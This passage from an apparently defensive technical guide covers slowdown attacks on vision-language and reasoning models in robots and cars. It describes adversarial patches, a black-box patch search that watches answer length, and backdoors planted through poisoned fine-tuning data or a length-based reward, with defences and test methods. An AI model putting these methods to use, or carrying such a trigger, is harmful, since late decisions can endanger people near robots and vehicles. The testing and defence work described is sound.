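Further tests on Qwen3-VL varied the size, position and type of patch. A patch of 48 by 48 pixels added 3.8 seconds, one of 96 by 96 added 6.7, and one of 224 by 224 added 11.9. The 96-by-96 patch added only 4.2 seconds when placed at random positions. Faint noise in place of a solid patch added less than 0.1 seconds. These figures are useful for comparing patches, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the settings. The same model and video collection gave averages of 173, 395 and 487 tokens in different parts of the study.

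Tang and colleagues also simulated a car that analyses a continuous video stream and finishes each decision before it starts the next. They calculated how a backlog builds up:

**delay of this decision = its own latency + max(0, delay of the previous decision − time between images)**

For example, suppose a car processes every image in order, a new image arrives every second, and each decision takes 15.6 seconds. The second decision is then 30 seconds late and the tenth is 147 seconds late. A car that discards old images and takes the newest one would never be more than about two decisions, or 31 seconds, behind. An assessor should find out which method the robot uses, because a queue of old images makes any slowdown attack much worse.

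A safety violation in this simulation means that the calculated delay left a human driver too little time to take over, based on a takeover time of 2.72 seconds. No simulated car braked late or hit anything.

### An attack that needs only the length of the answer

*ChronoPatch* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can find effective patches by observing only the length of the model's answers, without knowing its parameters or token probabilities.

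The search begins with 100 versions of a photograph, each with randomly textured patches that cover up to 5 percent of its area. The model answers a question about each version. The program keeps the 32 versions that produced the longest answers, recombines and slightly changes their patches, and repeats the process until an answer reaches the token limit. A second stage makes the patches as faint as possible while keeping the answer at least 1.3 or 2 times its normal length, depending on the model.

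The table shows the results for MS-COCO photographs. The last two columns give the share of four-word sequences that repeat an earlier one.

| Model | Increase in length | Increase in latency | Repetition, clean | Repetition, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-Large | 48% | 48% | 0.01% | 2.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 45% | 47% | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3-VL (8 billion parameters) | 133% | 142% | 0.4% | 29.5% |
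| InternVL3 | 320% | 293% | 8.1% | 65.8% |

Qwen3-VL generated about 535 extra tokens and InternVL3 about 780, nearly reaching the limit of 1,024. At Alpamayo 1.5's generation speed, those tokens would add roughly 9 and 14 seconds. LLaVA-1.5 generated only about 58 extra tokens, which would add about one second.

The search needed an average of 312 queries to make the smallest of four Qwen3-VL models reach the token limit, and 1,093 for the largest. Within 500 queries, the attack succeeded on 92 percent of images for the smallest model and 36 percent for the largest. An attacker could not show a passing robot hundreds of versions of the same scene, but if the robot uses a public model, the attacker can run the search on a downloaded copy or through a commercial service.

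Xing and colleagues also tested three commercial services, with at most 500 queries each. Answers grew by 82 percent for ChatGPT-5, 42 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 38 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Latency rose to 2.25, 1.82 and 2.29 times its normal value. The extra text explains only part of these delays. By the latency formula, Claude's 38 percent more tokens can make an answer take at most 1.38 times as long if input processing and writing speed stay the same. The rest of the delay must have another cause, such as varying server load. The increase in length is therefore better evidence than the increase in latency that the attack works on these services.

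### 3D scans

Some robots also use 3D scans, often stored as point clouds, which are lists of measured positions in space. A vision-language model that processes point clouds still generates its answer one token at a time, so suppressing the end signal could in principle delay that answer too.

*On the Adversarial Robustness of 3D Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes two attacks on models that interpret 3D scans. One disturbs the vectors that the model computes from the scan, and the other targets the output tokens directly. Both aim to corrupt the answer, so they are only indirect evidence about delay. The paper notes that small shifts in a point cloud are often easier to see than small changes to pixels, and that limiting the size of the shifts does not reliably prevent odd deformations. Someone inspecting a stored scan, such as a map of a building, would therefore be more likely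 to notice tampering. This is less useful for live scans, because people rarely look at them.

An altered scan can also slow a robot before its model writes anything. Gao and colleagues cite SlowLiDAR, a 2023 attack that slows object detection in laser scans. Token counts would not reveal this delay, or one caused by an attack on object tracking, so the tester has to time those parts of the system separately.

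### Repetition and reasoning in the log

Altered images mostly keep a model from stopping, whereas signs and decoy puzzles mostly give it extra work. For example, MiMo-VL was the only model in the Hidden Tail tests with a reasoning stage. Under attack, its output grew from 324 to 1,831 tokens, but its visible text grew only from 323 to 468. Most of the delay came from repeated control tokens rather than a longer reasoning trace.

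| Cause of the delay | Appearance in the log | Filter that might help |
|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning | coherent steps that keep returning to the problem | a limit on reasoning |
| Repetitive answer | the same phrases many times over | a repetition detector |
| Varied rambling | new statements, often about objects that are not there | a limit on the whole output |
| Hidden tail | a normal answer, then one control token repeated | acting on the first complete decision |

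The log has to contain the raw output, including control tokens. If the software removes these tokens before it saves the text, a Hidden Tail attack on Qwen2.5-VL looks like an ordinary 160-token answer that took 49 seconds with no visible cause.

Repetition detectors have clear limits. Xing and colleagues tried one that stops the model when more than 30 percent of the four-word sequences in a window of 128 tokens are repeats. It stopped only 29 of 100 attacked answers on Qwen3-VL and 26 of 100 on InternVL3, shortening attacked answers by 27 percent and 36 percent respectively. It would rarely stop the attacked answers of BLIP-Large or LLaVA-1.5 because they contain few repeats. It may also act too late for a robot. Alpamayo 1.5 needs 2.3 seconds to write 128 tokens, almost all of the 2.4 seconds of slack that the car on an open street had.

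A repetition penalty, which makes words less likely once the model has used them, worked better. It shortened attacked answers by 45 percent on Qwen3-VL and 66 percent on InternVL3. But it changed 94 of 100 clean answers on Qwen3-VL and 51 of 100 on InternVL3, which could cause serious trouble for a robot that has to write commands in a fixed format.

Processing the image beforehand weakens the attack but does not stop it. Compression, blurring, resizing or coarser colours reduced the extra latency on Qwen3-VL from 142 percent to between 50 and 75 percent.

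### Getting an altered image to a robot

These experiments edited image or video files directly, so they do not show whether a printed patch would still work when filmed by a moving camera. The tests by Han and colleagues used printed signs, so they are stronger evidence of a physical risk. An attacker could use an altered image in three ways.

**Downloaded images** are the most realistic route for this attack. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who posts altered pictures online, where other people's software later retrieves them. A robot that looks up a photograph of a spare part or opens a floor plan could download one of these pictures with the alterations intact.

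An attacker who can **tamper with the camera data** also has exact control of the pixels, but can usually delay the robot more simply by holding back images. So ordinary protection of the camera link and the robot's software matters more than the model's resistance to altered pixels.

A printed patch would have to work despite changes in distance, angle, light and focus. Faint pixel changes probably would not. The solid patch by Tang and colleagues is a better candidate, but they placed it in the same corner of every frame. A sticker on the windscreen or on a visible part of the robot would also stay in one place in the image, but a roadside poster would move across it as the car passes. The high-contrast patches from the first stage of ChronoPatch might also print well, since the second stage fades them only to make them less noticeable.

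The attacker also needs a suitable model on which to prepare the images. Gao and colleagues found that images prepared for three other models made MiniGPT-4's answers 5 to 7 times as long. Two of those models, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, are closely related to MiniGPT-4, which probably helped. Some of the study's other transfer results look unreliable. In one case, BLIP supposedly took 10 seconds to write 49 tokens, although it wrote 319 in 5 seconds when attacked with images prepared for it.

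Attack images transferred between models much less in later tests. When Wang and colleagues tested Verbose Images on a model they weren't made for, the answers ranged from 7 percent shorter to 18 percent longer than normal. Hidden Tail images made for one size of Qwen2.5-VL had little effect on other sizes of the same model. Changing the model therefore often defeats an existing image, but an attacker can make a new one if the new model is public.

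### Running the test

Developers can measure the longest delay without an attack image. In a test build with the motors disabled, the developer blocks the end signal so that the model writes until it reaches its token limit. With a limit of 512 tokens, Alpamayo 1.5 would take about 9.5 seconds. If the longest delay is shorter than the robot's deadline, an image that only lengthens the text cannot make the robot miss that deadline.

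If the worst case is too long, the tester should list every way an image file can reach the model and test those first. The tester needs images altered for the robot's exact model, along with the originals, copies with random noise and compressed copies. The tests should use the robot's production prompt, because an image that prolongs a description may not prolong a one-word decision.

The last test uses a printed patch, first fixed to a part of the robot that the camera can see and then placed on objects along the route. The tester should record the same measurements as in the sign tests, plus the position of the first complete decision. The chosen action is especially important here because some altered images can freeze a robot without adding computation, which a latency test alone would miss.

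## Checking the model for planted triggers

Every attack described so far works on a model that nobody has tampered with. An attacker who gets access to a model before the buyer does can plant a backdoor by training the model to answer at its usual length until a trigger appears, then slow down by writing far more than the task needs. The trigger can be as ordinary as a reflection on a windscreen, so inspecting the input may reveal nothing wrong.

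### How training plants a delay

Developers usually adapt an existing model to a robot by fine-tuning, which means training it further on examples of the job. Each example pairs an input with the answer the model should write. To plant a delay, an attacker adds the trigger to some inputs and puts a long passage before their correct answers. The other examples keep their short answers. The model can fit both groups only by using the trigger to tell them apart, so it learns to write at length when the trigger is present and to behave normally otherwise.

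A supplier of training data can plant a trigger just by changing the examples. A company that fine-tunes models for others also controls the training procedure, and the publisher of a downloaded model controls everything up to the download. In every case, someone must later put the trigger in front of the robot, unless the attacker chose one that the robot will encounter anyway.

The attacker may need very few examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained text models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters to write gibberish after a trigger. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although they made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data.

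### The reflection backdoor

*Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes planting a delay in two models that answer questions about traffic. The training data came from DriveLM, a collection of questions and answers about driving scenes, each with images from six cameras. In 10 percent of the training examples, software laid a faint reflection of an object over the front camera's image, and either a funny story or a notice that the model needed an update came before the correct answer.

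They fine-tuned Qwen2-VL, with two billion parameters, and LLaMA-Adapter, with seven billion. The table shows the percentage of test images with a reflection that set off the planted text:

| Reflected object | Qwen2-VL, story | Qwen2-VL, notice | LLaMA-Adapter, story | LLaMA-Adapter, notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4 | 46 | 24 | 22 |
| Bus | 0.03 | 19 | 13 | 29 |
| Bicycle | 22 | 39 | 24 | 43 |
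| Motorbike | 6 | 12 | 28 | 42 |
| Bird | 0.1 | 43 | 14 | 32 |
| Person | 0 | 36 | 23 | 36 |

In every case, the trigger failed more often than it worked. The notice usually had the higher success rate, but the paper's example is only two short sentences, so it may add much less delay than a story.

Liu and colleagues measured the delay in words rather than seconds. With the motorbike reflection and the story, LLaMA-Adapter's answers grew from 176.7 to 228.8 words on average. At roughly 1.3 tokens per word, Alpamayo 1.5 would take about 1.2 seconds to write the extra 52 words, half the time the car on an open street had to spare. But only 28 percent of those answers contained the story. If the others kept their normal length, each story added about 186 words, which would take about 4.3 seconds to write, and the car would miss its deadline whenever the trigger worked.

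More poisoned examples made the trigger more reliable. With the bicycle reflection as the trigger, the attack on LLaMA-Adapter succeeded 3 percent of the time when 5 percent of the training data was poisoned, and 71 percent of the time when 20 percent was poisoned. The paper gives identical figures for the story and the notice at three of the four poisoning rates, so the two sets of results may not come from separate experiments.

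The trigger also worked in places where the attacker had not planted it. When the model had learned it from the front camera, moving the reflection to the back camera lowered the attack's success rate only from 43 to 37 percent. A model trained on bicycle reflections often also responded to motorbikes, and sometimes to unrelated objects, though less often.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two models, one data set and one kind of trigger, worked mainly with the front camera, and tried no defences. They also added every reflection with software. Nobody has shown that a real reflection, which shifts and fades as the car moves, would have the same effect.

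### A delay planted through the reward

In *SlowBA*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2026) attacked agents that operate a computer or phone by looking at the screen. Their trigger was a realistic pop-up window, such as a website's request to show notifications. When 30 people judged 50 screenshots with such pop-ups, they marked only about 6 percent as abnormal.

The training has two stages. In the first, the agent learns from examples that pair a pop-up with very long reasoning and the correct action. The second uses reinforcement learning, in which the agent writes several answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score depends only on length:

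- with the pop-up, 2 × length / 8,192
- without it, 0 if the answer is shorter than 1,024 tokens
- without it, −length / 8,192 if the answer is longer

The attack needs both stages. After only the first, the agent wrote about 800 tokens with or without the pop-up, and after only the second, it wrote about 130 either way. After both, it wrote 722 tokens with the pop-up and 158 without it. The attacker has to set the score, so a fine-tuning company or a publisher could carry out the attack, but a supplier who delivers only examples could not.

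On web pages, the pop-up increased answer length by 359 percent and latency by 67 percent. On phone screens, it increased length by 178 percent and latency by 191 percent. The lengths are better evidence because some of the reported times look wrong. The paper gives 114 seconds for an average clean answer of 158 tokens, yet in a test on a real ticket website, the same kind of agent completed a whole purchase in 8.98 seconds without the pop-up and 15.47 seconds with it.

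An accuracy test could show signs of the attack. On web pages, the tampered agent chose the right action 63 percent of the time without the pop-up and 49 percent with it. But the untampered agent also did worse when a pop-up was in the way, so a tester might attribute the drop to the pop-up itself rather than to tampering.

### Triggers that set the length of reasoning

Attacks on text models show that planted delays can be large and adjustable. In *BadThink* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the trigger was an oddly formal request to check the reasoning. It made models write a long, fluent passage with no real steps before they solved a mathematics problem. Reasoning traces grew up to 18-fold on MATH-500 and 64-fold on a set of easier problems. With a 32-billion-parameter model, a typical answer took 3–5 minutes instead of 5–10 seconds.

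These ratios come from 15 questions per test, after the researchers removed outliers. The larger models' accuracy changed little, but two smaller models' accuracy shifted by more than 80 percentage points on the easier problems.

Yi, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *BadReasoner*, built an adjustable trigger. Each repetition of a keyword makes the model add one more redundant check to its reasoning. On simple mathematics problems, a tampered version of DeepSeek-R1 with seven billion parameters wrote 135 tokens without the keyword, 315 with one repetition and 458 with two. A model trained with up to three repetitions reasoned even longer when given a fourth. The attack needed as few as 20 poisoned examples for each setting.

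Accuracy usually rose with the extra checks, so someone who looked only at the answers might prefer the tampered model. An attacker can also choose a delay small enough that a monitor for extreme outputs would miss it. Even one trigger keyword added 180 tokens, which would take Alpamayo 1.5 about 3.2 seconds to generate.

None of these four backdoors has delayed a physical robot. The reflection backdoor comes closest, since it was tested on stored images from real driving. SlowBA was tested on screens, and BadThink and BadReasoner on text alone. These tests show that training can plant a delay, but not how often a moving robot would recognise the trigger or what it would do during the delay.

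### What a buyer can check

Passing a test on clean inputs is weak evidence that a model has no planted trigger, because the attacker trains the model to pass such tests. In the BadReasoner experiment, the tampered model wrote 135 tokens when the trigger was absent, and a model fine-tuned without tampering wrote 150. More clean questions would not have exposed the tampering. The buyer needs evidence about where the model came from and how it behaves when something unusual is in view.

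The first check is the model's provenance. The buyer should record the base model, who fine-tuned it, which data they used and how they scored its answers. A matching checksum confirms that the file is the one the publisher released, but a dishonest publisher can tamper with the file before releasing it. Li and colleagues point out that public model-sharing sites accept uploads without special security screening.

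If the training data are available, the buyer can easily sort the examples by answer length, which would probably reveal the stories in the reflection attack. Sorting would not reveal SlowBA's scoring rule, so the buyer also needs the training code. None of the four studies tested such an inspection.

Training a trial model on one supplier's data can also give false reassurance. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 number lists written by a model that had been told to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and each request for a list included the name Michael. Trained on these lists alone, the model never answered in German. After the researchers mixed in 100,000 clean lists, it answered in German to 72 percent of prompts that mentioned Michael, because the contrast with the clean lists tied German to the name. The researchers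 did not test delays, but their result is a good reason to examine the full training mixture instead of each supplier's part.

The second check is **a comparison of output lengths with the base model**, using the same inputs with and without a suspicious feature:

**excess length = (supplied model with the feature − supplied model without it) − (base model with the feature − base model without it)**

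The subtraction matters because some features, such as a request for careful reasoning, lengthen any model's answers. In the BadReasoner experiment, using the model fine-tuned without the backdoor as the reference, two keywords give (458 − 135) − (130 − 150) = 343 extra tokens. The comparison would have exposed the backdoor only if the tester had included the keyword. It also fails if the base model has the same backdoor.

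The third check therefore **varies what the robot sees**. A tester can place different objects in the scene, add reflections to each camera's images, and show pop-ups or notices the robot might meet on a screen. Backdoors transferred between bicycles and motorbikes, which suggests that something roughly similar to the trigger can be enough to activate them. If the right reflection works 24 percent of the time, 11 independent images give a 95 percent chance that it works at least once. At the 3 percent success rate of the weakest bicycle backdoor, the tester would need about 100 images for the same chance.

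Text triggers can be much more exact. Souly and colleagues found that phrases that looked similar to their trigger hardly ever set off the backdoor, so a tester who tries thousands of phrases may still miss the right one. Even if a test with varied inputs finds no backdoor, the model may have one.

**Retraining on clean data** is a partial remedy. After Li and colleagues retrained SlowBA's agent, the pop-up still lengthened its answers by 275 percent, down from 359 percent. BadReasoner's backdoor still worked after retraining on 100 clean examples. Souly and colleagues found that longer training on clean data slowly weakened their backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it.

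Evidence from a physical robot is also discouraging, although it concerns wrong actions, not delay. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) planted a trigger in the parts of a robot model that fine-tuning barely changes, such as the part that processes images. After fine-tuning on clean data, the attack still succeeded 79.8 percent of the time on a real robot arm, compared with 36.6 percent for an earlier method. Retraining can therefore leave a backdoor largely intact if it was designed to survive, even though it can remove much of a carelessly planted one. A buyer who retrains a model should repeat the other checks afterwards.

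Automatic scanners cannot yet reliably find planted triggers. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger phrase from the parameters of small text models in all 14 ordinary cases, but attackers could hide the phrase by training against the method. The method also could not identify a reflection used as a trigger, because a reflection is not a word in the model's vocabulary. Another scanner samples text freely from the model to find a trigger it may have memorised. When *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this on a different backdoor, one sample in 512 was related to it.

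*TrustVLA* (2026) describes a defence that looks for visual triggers while a robot model runs. It is designed for triggers confined to one part of the image, such as a patch or an object, and does not guarantee recovery from triggers that cover the whole image, as a filter does. A broad reflection across the windscreen could be a trigger of the second kind.

### Why an output limit still works

A limit on output stops the model at the same point whether the cause is a puzzle, an altered image or a planted reflection, so it does not depend on recognising the trigger. Gu and colleagues say that an external limit also stops a model after attackers have altered a few of its bits so that it never ends its answer.

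The limit has to be in software that the buyer controls, because the publisher of a downloaded model can set the default limit in its configuration. Telling the model in the prompt to be brief is not enough. When Yi and colleagues told their tampered models to be as concise as possible, the trigger still made the reasoning about twice as long or longer.

A generous token limit also does little to prevent the slowdown. With a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer, SlowBA's pop-up still increased latency by 49 percent, because the average triggered answer was far shorter than the limit. The limit has to be based on the robot's slack, as the section on reasoning budgets explains.

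In the reflection attack, however, the story comes before the answer, so a tight limit may cut the model off before it answers. The robot then detects on time that it has no decision, and it needs a safe action that does not depend on the model.

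## Judging whether a slower model means a failed robot

A tester who finds an input that makes the model five times slower still has to work out whether the robot will miss a deadline. Other parts of the robot may take most of the decision time, or the robot may have enough slack to absorb the delay. Even if a decision is late, the controller may handle it safely.

### From a slower model to a slower robot

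Let T be the robot's normal decision time, from the camera image to the motor command, and let f be the share of that time that the model takes. If an attack makes the model A times slower, the model's part grows from f × T to A × f × T. The other parts still take (1 − f) × T. Adding the two and dividing by T gives

**end-to-end slowdown = 1 + f × (A − 1)**

The robot misses its deadline D when this slowdown multiplied by T is greater than D. Solving for A gives

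**missed deadline if A > 1 + (D/T − 1) / f**

Suppose two robots each normally decide in 1 second and have a deadline of 2.5 seconds. In the first, the model takes 80 percent of the normal decision time, so the robot misses its deadline if the model slows by a factor of more than 1 + 1.5/0.8, or about 2.9. In the second, the model takes 30 percent, so the threshold is 1 + 1.5/0.3, or 6. If the model takes five times as long as usual, the first robot decides in 4.2 seconds and misses its deadline, while the second decides in 2.2 seconds and meets it.

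Gu and colleagues present both formulas as a first approximation. The formulas assume that the parts run one after another and that the attack slows only one of them.

A slowdown in a single stage of the model can be judged the same way. Writing the reasoning trace takes 38 percent of Alpamayo 1.5's 717 milliseconds. The car on an open street has 3.2 seconds to decide, so writing the trace would have to take about ten times as long as usual to make the car late.

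The threshold can't be calculated for a model like Alpamayo 2 Edge, which writes no reasoning on routine scenes. The normal share of writing is then zero, and the calculation divides by it. An attack that starts a long trace could still delay the car, so the tester should compare the added seconds with the slack directly.

### Six conditions that decide the outcome

Gu and colleagues identify six conditions that determine whether a slower model makes the whole system fail. All six depend on the system around the model, so testing the model alone cannot show whether they are met.

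**The share of the critical path** is f in the formulas. The critical path is the chain of steps that the robot's action has to wait for. *SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) attacked the software that detects and follows objects in a car's camera images. On average, latency rose by 453.8 times its normal value in the tracking stage but by only 28.4 times in the whole camera pipeline. By the formula, tracking normally took about 6 percent of the pipeline's time. The results for individual pipelines imply shares between about 2 and 44 percent, so a slowdown measured on one pipeline is a poor guide to the slowdown on another.

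An attacker can sometimes influence the share, because in some systems one model's output decides which other models run. The attacker can then steer the system towards the route that needs the most computation. Gu and colleagues cite an attack called AESOP that increased computation 2,407-fold this way, whereas targeting only the most vulnerable model increased it 117-fold.

**The ceiling** is the most delay an attack can cause, and the tester has to compare it with the slack. For a model that writes text, the token limit sets the ceiling. If the example robot has 1.5 seconds of slack and its model writes 15 tokens per second, a limit no more than 22 tokens above the length of a normal answer would keep it on time. Developers often set limits far above normal use. In one study that Gu and colleagues cite, 1,370 of 1,455 public translation models had limits of 500 to 600 tokens, much more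 than a typical translation needs.

The strength of the attack also matters. An attack called TrackFlood used faint image changes to slow one tracking pipeline by 9 to 47 percent, but the pipeline still met all its 33-millisecond deadlines. With changes four times as strong, another pipeline took up to 13.5 times as long and missed every deadline.

Existing limits can turn a delay into a different failure. If a timeout leaves the robot with no decision instead of a late one, a tester who records only latency would miss the harm. In the AESOP experiments, a system with limited buffers and confidence checks either slowed from 0.578 inputs per second to 0.006 under attack or discarded 96.7 percent of its data.

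The effects of a brief attack last longer when it causes extra work to accumulate. In a test of SlowTrack on a small onboard computer, the number of objects in the tracker's memory grew from about 20 to 1,678, and the tracker had to compare each new frame with all of them. A robot that reasons in text can accumulate similar extra work if its software queues old images or stores long reasoning traces as notes that the model must reread at every later decision.

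When users share a computer, one user's requests can delay another's. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on a server with one data-centre graphics card and an eight-billion-parameter language model. In the first test, an attacker sent 50 to 75 percent of the requests and made the model write very long answers. Other users waited only 3 to 5.7 percent longer for their first token, and each token took about 5 milliseconds (7 percent) longer.

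The effect was small because the server used continuous batching, which lets it replace a finished request with a waiting one after any token. A short request can therefore start and finish while a long one is still running. Delays were much larger when the attack filled the server's memory. New requests then had to wait, and the server repeatedly paused running requests and later restored or redid their work. Other users waited up to 742 times as long as normal for their first token. Each later token took 1.5 to 4 times as long as under earlier attacks.

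These results help explain the larger effects in two earlier experiments. The server simulated in *ReasoningBomb* handled requests strictly in order of arrival, and the graphics cards in *ThinkTrap* ran out of memory. To find out whether other customers can delay a robot, an operator should therefore check how the server schedules requests and how close its memory is to full. A slow server increases A even if the robot's own trace is of normal length. If writing takes nearly all of the model's time, a fourfold drop in writing speed would make the example robot with a threshold of 2.9 miss its deadline.

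Attackers can also target robots that handle easy cases on board and send hard ones to a server. Gu and colleagues' GateDrain attack makes small changes to images that lower the onboard model's confidence, so it sends more of them to the server. The share sent rose from 46.3 to 99.9 percent, which doubled the server's work. A server near its capacity can't absorb that increase. Other users' 99th-percentile delay, which one in a hundred of their requests exceeds, became 2.3 to 12.8 times as long, depending on how the requests were spread over time.

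The last condition is **what the robot does with a late result**. One robot may continue with an old plan and hit something, while another may stop and only lose time, so a tester must state which response the robot used. A later section covers how to choose that response. Other parts of the robot can also mask an error completely. For example, Gu and colleagues cite evidence that an attack on object detection may need a success rate above 98 percent to change the tracker's output.

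### Measuring missed deadlines

A sound test pairs every attacked input with a clean one, run with the same scene, prompt, output limit and background load. The tester should choose the clean inputs before seeing the attacked results, because it is easy to pick unusually fast ones afterwards and inflate the slowdown ratio.

The number of different scenes matters more than the number of runs. A test that runs each of ten scenes thirty times gives ten independent comparisons, not 300.

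Testers have to measure latency on the robot's own computer with its usual software running, since memory traffic, heat and other programs affect speed. Logged token counts are easier to compare across machines. If token counts double but latency grows fivefold, something besides longer reasoning is slowing the robot.

Because averages hide rare long delays, the tester also needs the 95th and 99th percentiles of latency. A robot that decides once a second makes 3,600 decisions an hour, so the slowest 1 percent occur about 36 times an hour. The tester needs 299 independent runs for a 95 percent chance of observing at least one of these slow decisions, and more to estimate the 99th percentile well.

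Latency percentiles still have to be compared with the deadline in each scene. The most direct result is

**added misses = share of deadlines missed under attack − share missed on clean inputs**

Gu and colleagues recommend this difference over a ratio because a well-built robot rarely misses a deadline on clean inputs. A rise from 0.1 to 5.1 percent is a 51-fold increase, while a rise from zero to 5.1 percent has no defined ratio, yet both add almost the same risk. The tester should also record how late each decision was, because a car that brakes later hits an obstacle at a higher speed.

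Two robots that miss the same share of deadlines can carry very different risks. Suppose each robot makes one decision a second and misses 10 deadlines out of 1,000. A robot whose misses are far apart soon gets a new decision after each one, while a robot that misses all 10 in a row has no usable decision for ten seconds. The test report should therefore give the longest run of misses.

Recovery time runs from the moment the trigger disappears until the robot meets its deadlines again. If the trigger was a sign, recovery can take as long as the reasoning trace it caused, or longer if the software queued images in the meantime.

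### How a ratio can exaggerate a delay

If an attack always makes the model generate tokens until it reaches the output limit, the token ratio depends on that limit and on the length of the clean answer. The table shows the effect of each separately, along with the added time at Alpamayo 1.5's generation speed.

| Clean answer | Output limit | Ratio | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 512 tokens | 25.6 | 8.7 s |
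| 20 tokens | 2,048 tokens | 102.4 | 36.0 s |
| 200 tokens | 512 tokens | 2.6 | 5.5 s |
| 200 tokens | 2,048 tokens | 10.2 | 32.8 s |

With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the robot with the short clean answer has a ratio ten times as high as the other robot's, but its added delay is only about 10 percent longer. Raising the limit from 512 to 2,048 multiplies both ratios by four, even though the attack is no better. The longer delay is real if the robot uses that limit in service, but the result mostly reflects the researchers' choice if they set the limit for their experiment.

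DeepSloth, an attack on image classifiers that split their work between a small device and a server, raised average latency to about 11 milliseconds on each of two sets of images. Clean images took 0.5 milliseconds on the first set and 7.4 on the second, so the ratio of attacked to clean latency was about 22 on the first and 1.5 on the second.

Gu and colleagues point out that a fivefold slowdown does no operational harm if the robot still meets its deadline, whereas a 1.5-fold slowdown can be catastrophic if the robot misses it. Readers can judge a slowdown ratio only if the tester also reports the clean time, the deadline, the output limit and the model's share of the decision time.

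### Simulated crashes from slow object tracking

The clearest evidence that a slowdown attack can cause crashes comes from older driving software that does not reason in text. In such software, a detector draws a box around each object in a camera frame, and a tracker matches the boxes to objects from earlier frames. The tracker keeps an object in memory for a while after it disappears, in case something has briefly hidden it. SlowTrack alters the images so that the detector reports false objects in changing parts of the picture. The tracker has to keep all of them in memory, so each frame takes longer to process.

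With one widely used tracker, SlowTrack raised latency to 1,082 milliseconds. Two earlier attacks aimed only at the detector, Overload and Phantom Sponges, reached 411 and 199 milliseconds. Ma and colleagues then added modelled delays to Baidu Apollo, a complete self-driving system, in a closed-loop simulation, where the car's actions changed what it saw next. In one scene another vehicle changed lanes, and in the other the car came to a junction with a stop sign.

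The car crashed in 95 percent of the runs with SlowTrack's delays and in none of the runs without an attack. These rates cover four trackers and two scenes, with ten runs for each combination. With earlier attacks, the car crashed in 41 percent of runs for Overload and 20 percent for Phantom Sponges, an average of about 30 percent.

The crash rates do not closely follow the measured latencies. SlowTrack slowed one tracker to 621 milliseconds on recorded video, and the simulated car crashed in 85 percent of runs. Overload slowed a different tracker to 3,195 milliseconds, but the car crashed in only half. Ma and colleagues say they based the simulated delays on measurements of one tracker, so it isn't clear what delay the car experienced in the other cases. The experiment is good evidence that perception delays can cause crashes, but weak evidence about how long a delay must be to cause one.

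The attack also makes tracking less accurate. In the later test on an onboard computer, SlowTrack's images lowered a standard tracking accuracy score from 57 to 1. A real car under this attack would have to deal with false objects as well as late information.

Ma and colleagues altered digital images and left physical tests for later. *SlowPerception* (2024) describes a similar attack that uses a projector to cast patterns into the driving environment. Its average latency was 2.5 seconds, and Gu and colleagues cite a collision rate of 97 percent in the accompanying simulation.

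In *Latency NMS Attacks* (2025), Monteuuis and colleagues found that related attacks work much less well outside the conditions they were designed for. They introduced a procedure called EVADE for testing whether an attack is practical. Using 15 detectors from the YOLO family, they applied it to four attacks, including Overload and Phantom Sponges, that target the step in which a detector removes duplicate boxes.

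The attacks did not produce the delays claimed for them, and they did not carry over to other versions or sizes of the detector. Some used a single pattern meant to work on any image, but a pattern made for one collection of road images failed on another. The delays were also short enough for the robot's later steps to tolerate.

That last result was partly calculated. Monteuuis and colleagues timed how long seven types of hardware took to remove duplicates from artificial sets of boxes, then compared the times with limits of 100 to 500 milliseconds. A graphics processor would stay within those limits for any number of boxes that a detector could produce. On an ordinary processor, the outcome depended on the detector's cap on boxes. An older version with a cap of 25,000 could be delayed by 2 seconds, while a newer one with a cap of 8,000 stayed under 500 milliseconds.

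EVADE did not test SlowTrack, which overloads the tracker and works even when the detector limits its boxes. But SlowTrack needs the detector's parameters, so it may also fail on an unfamiliar detector. Attacks on reasoning have transferred somewhat better to unfamiliar models, since Han and colleagues' sign texts slowed two models not used to develop them. Even so, a tester should repeat any attack on the robot's exact model and settings before treating a published delay as a risk to that robot.

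### Longer reasoning in driving models

In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) attacked Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5 by changing capital letters, scrambling words or adding wrong characters in the text prompt. They left the camera images unchanged. Speech recognition and other software could introduce similar errors. If the developer sets the prompt in advance, an attacker would need access to the car's software to alter it. Navigation commands, which Alpamayo 1.5 also accepts, are probably easier to access.

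The paper's highest success rates, 89 and 72 percent, are for attacks meant to change the content of the reasoning and the car's path. The slowdown attack aimed only to lengthen the reasoning trace, and it succeeded less often.

In the open-loop test, the models processed 195 recorded scenes, and their decisions had no effect on the next image. For each scene, the researchers tried up to 100 damaged prompts and counted a success if one made the reasoning trace at least twice as long. They succeeded on 24.8 percent of scenes with Alpamayo 1 and 10.2 percent with Alpamayo 1.5. When they damaged only the navigation commands, they succeeded on 10.5 percent of scenes with Alpamayo 1.5. Heavier damage raised the rate for Alpamayo 1 to 31.7 percent, and lighter damage lowered it to 13.7 percent.

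These rates may partly reflect ordinary variation between runs. The attack had up to 100 chances to produce a long trace, and the comparison used only one trace from the clean prompt. If the length of a model's traces varies from run to run, 100 clean runs might also include one twice as long as that trace.

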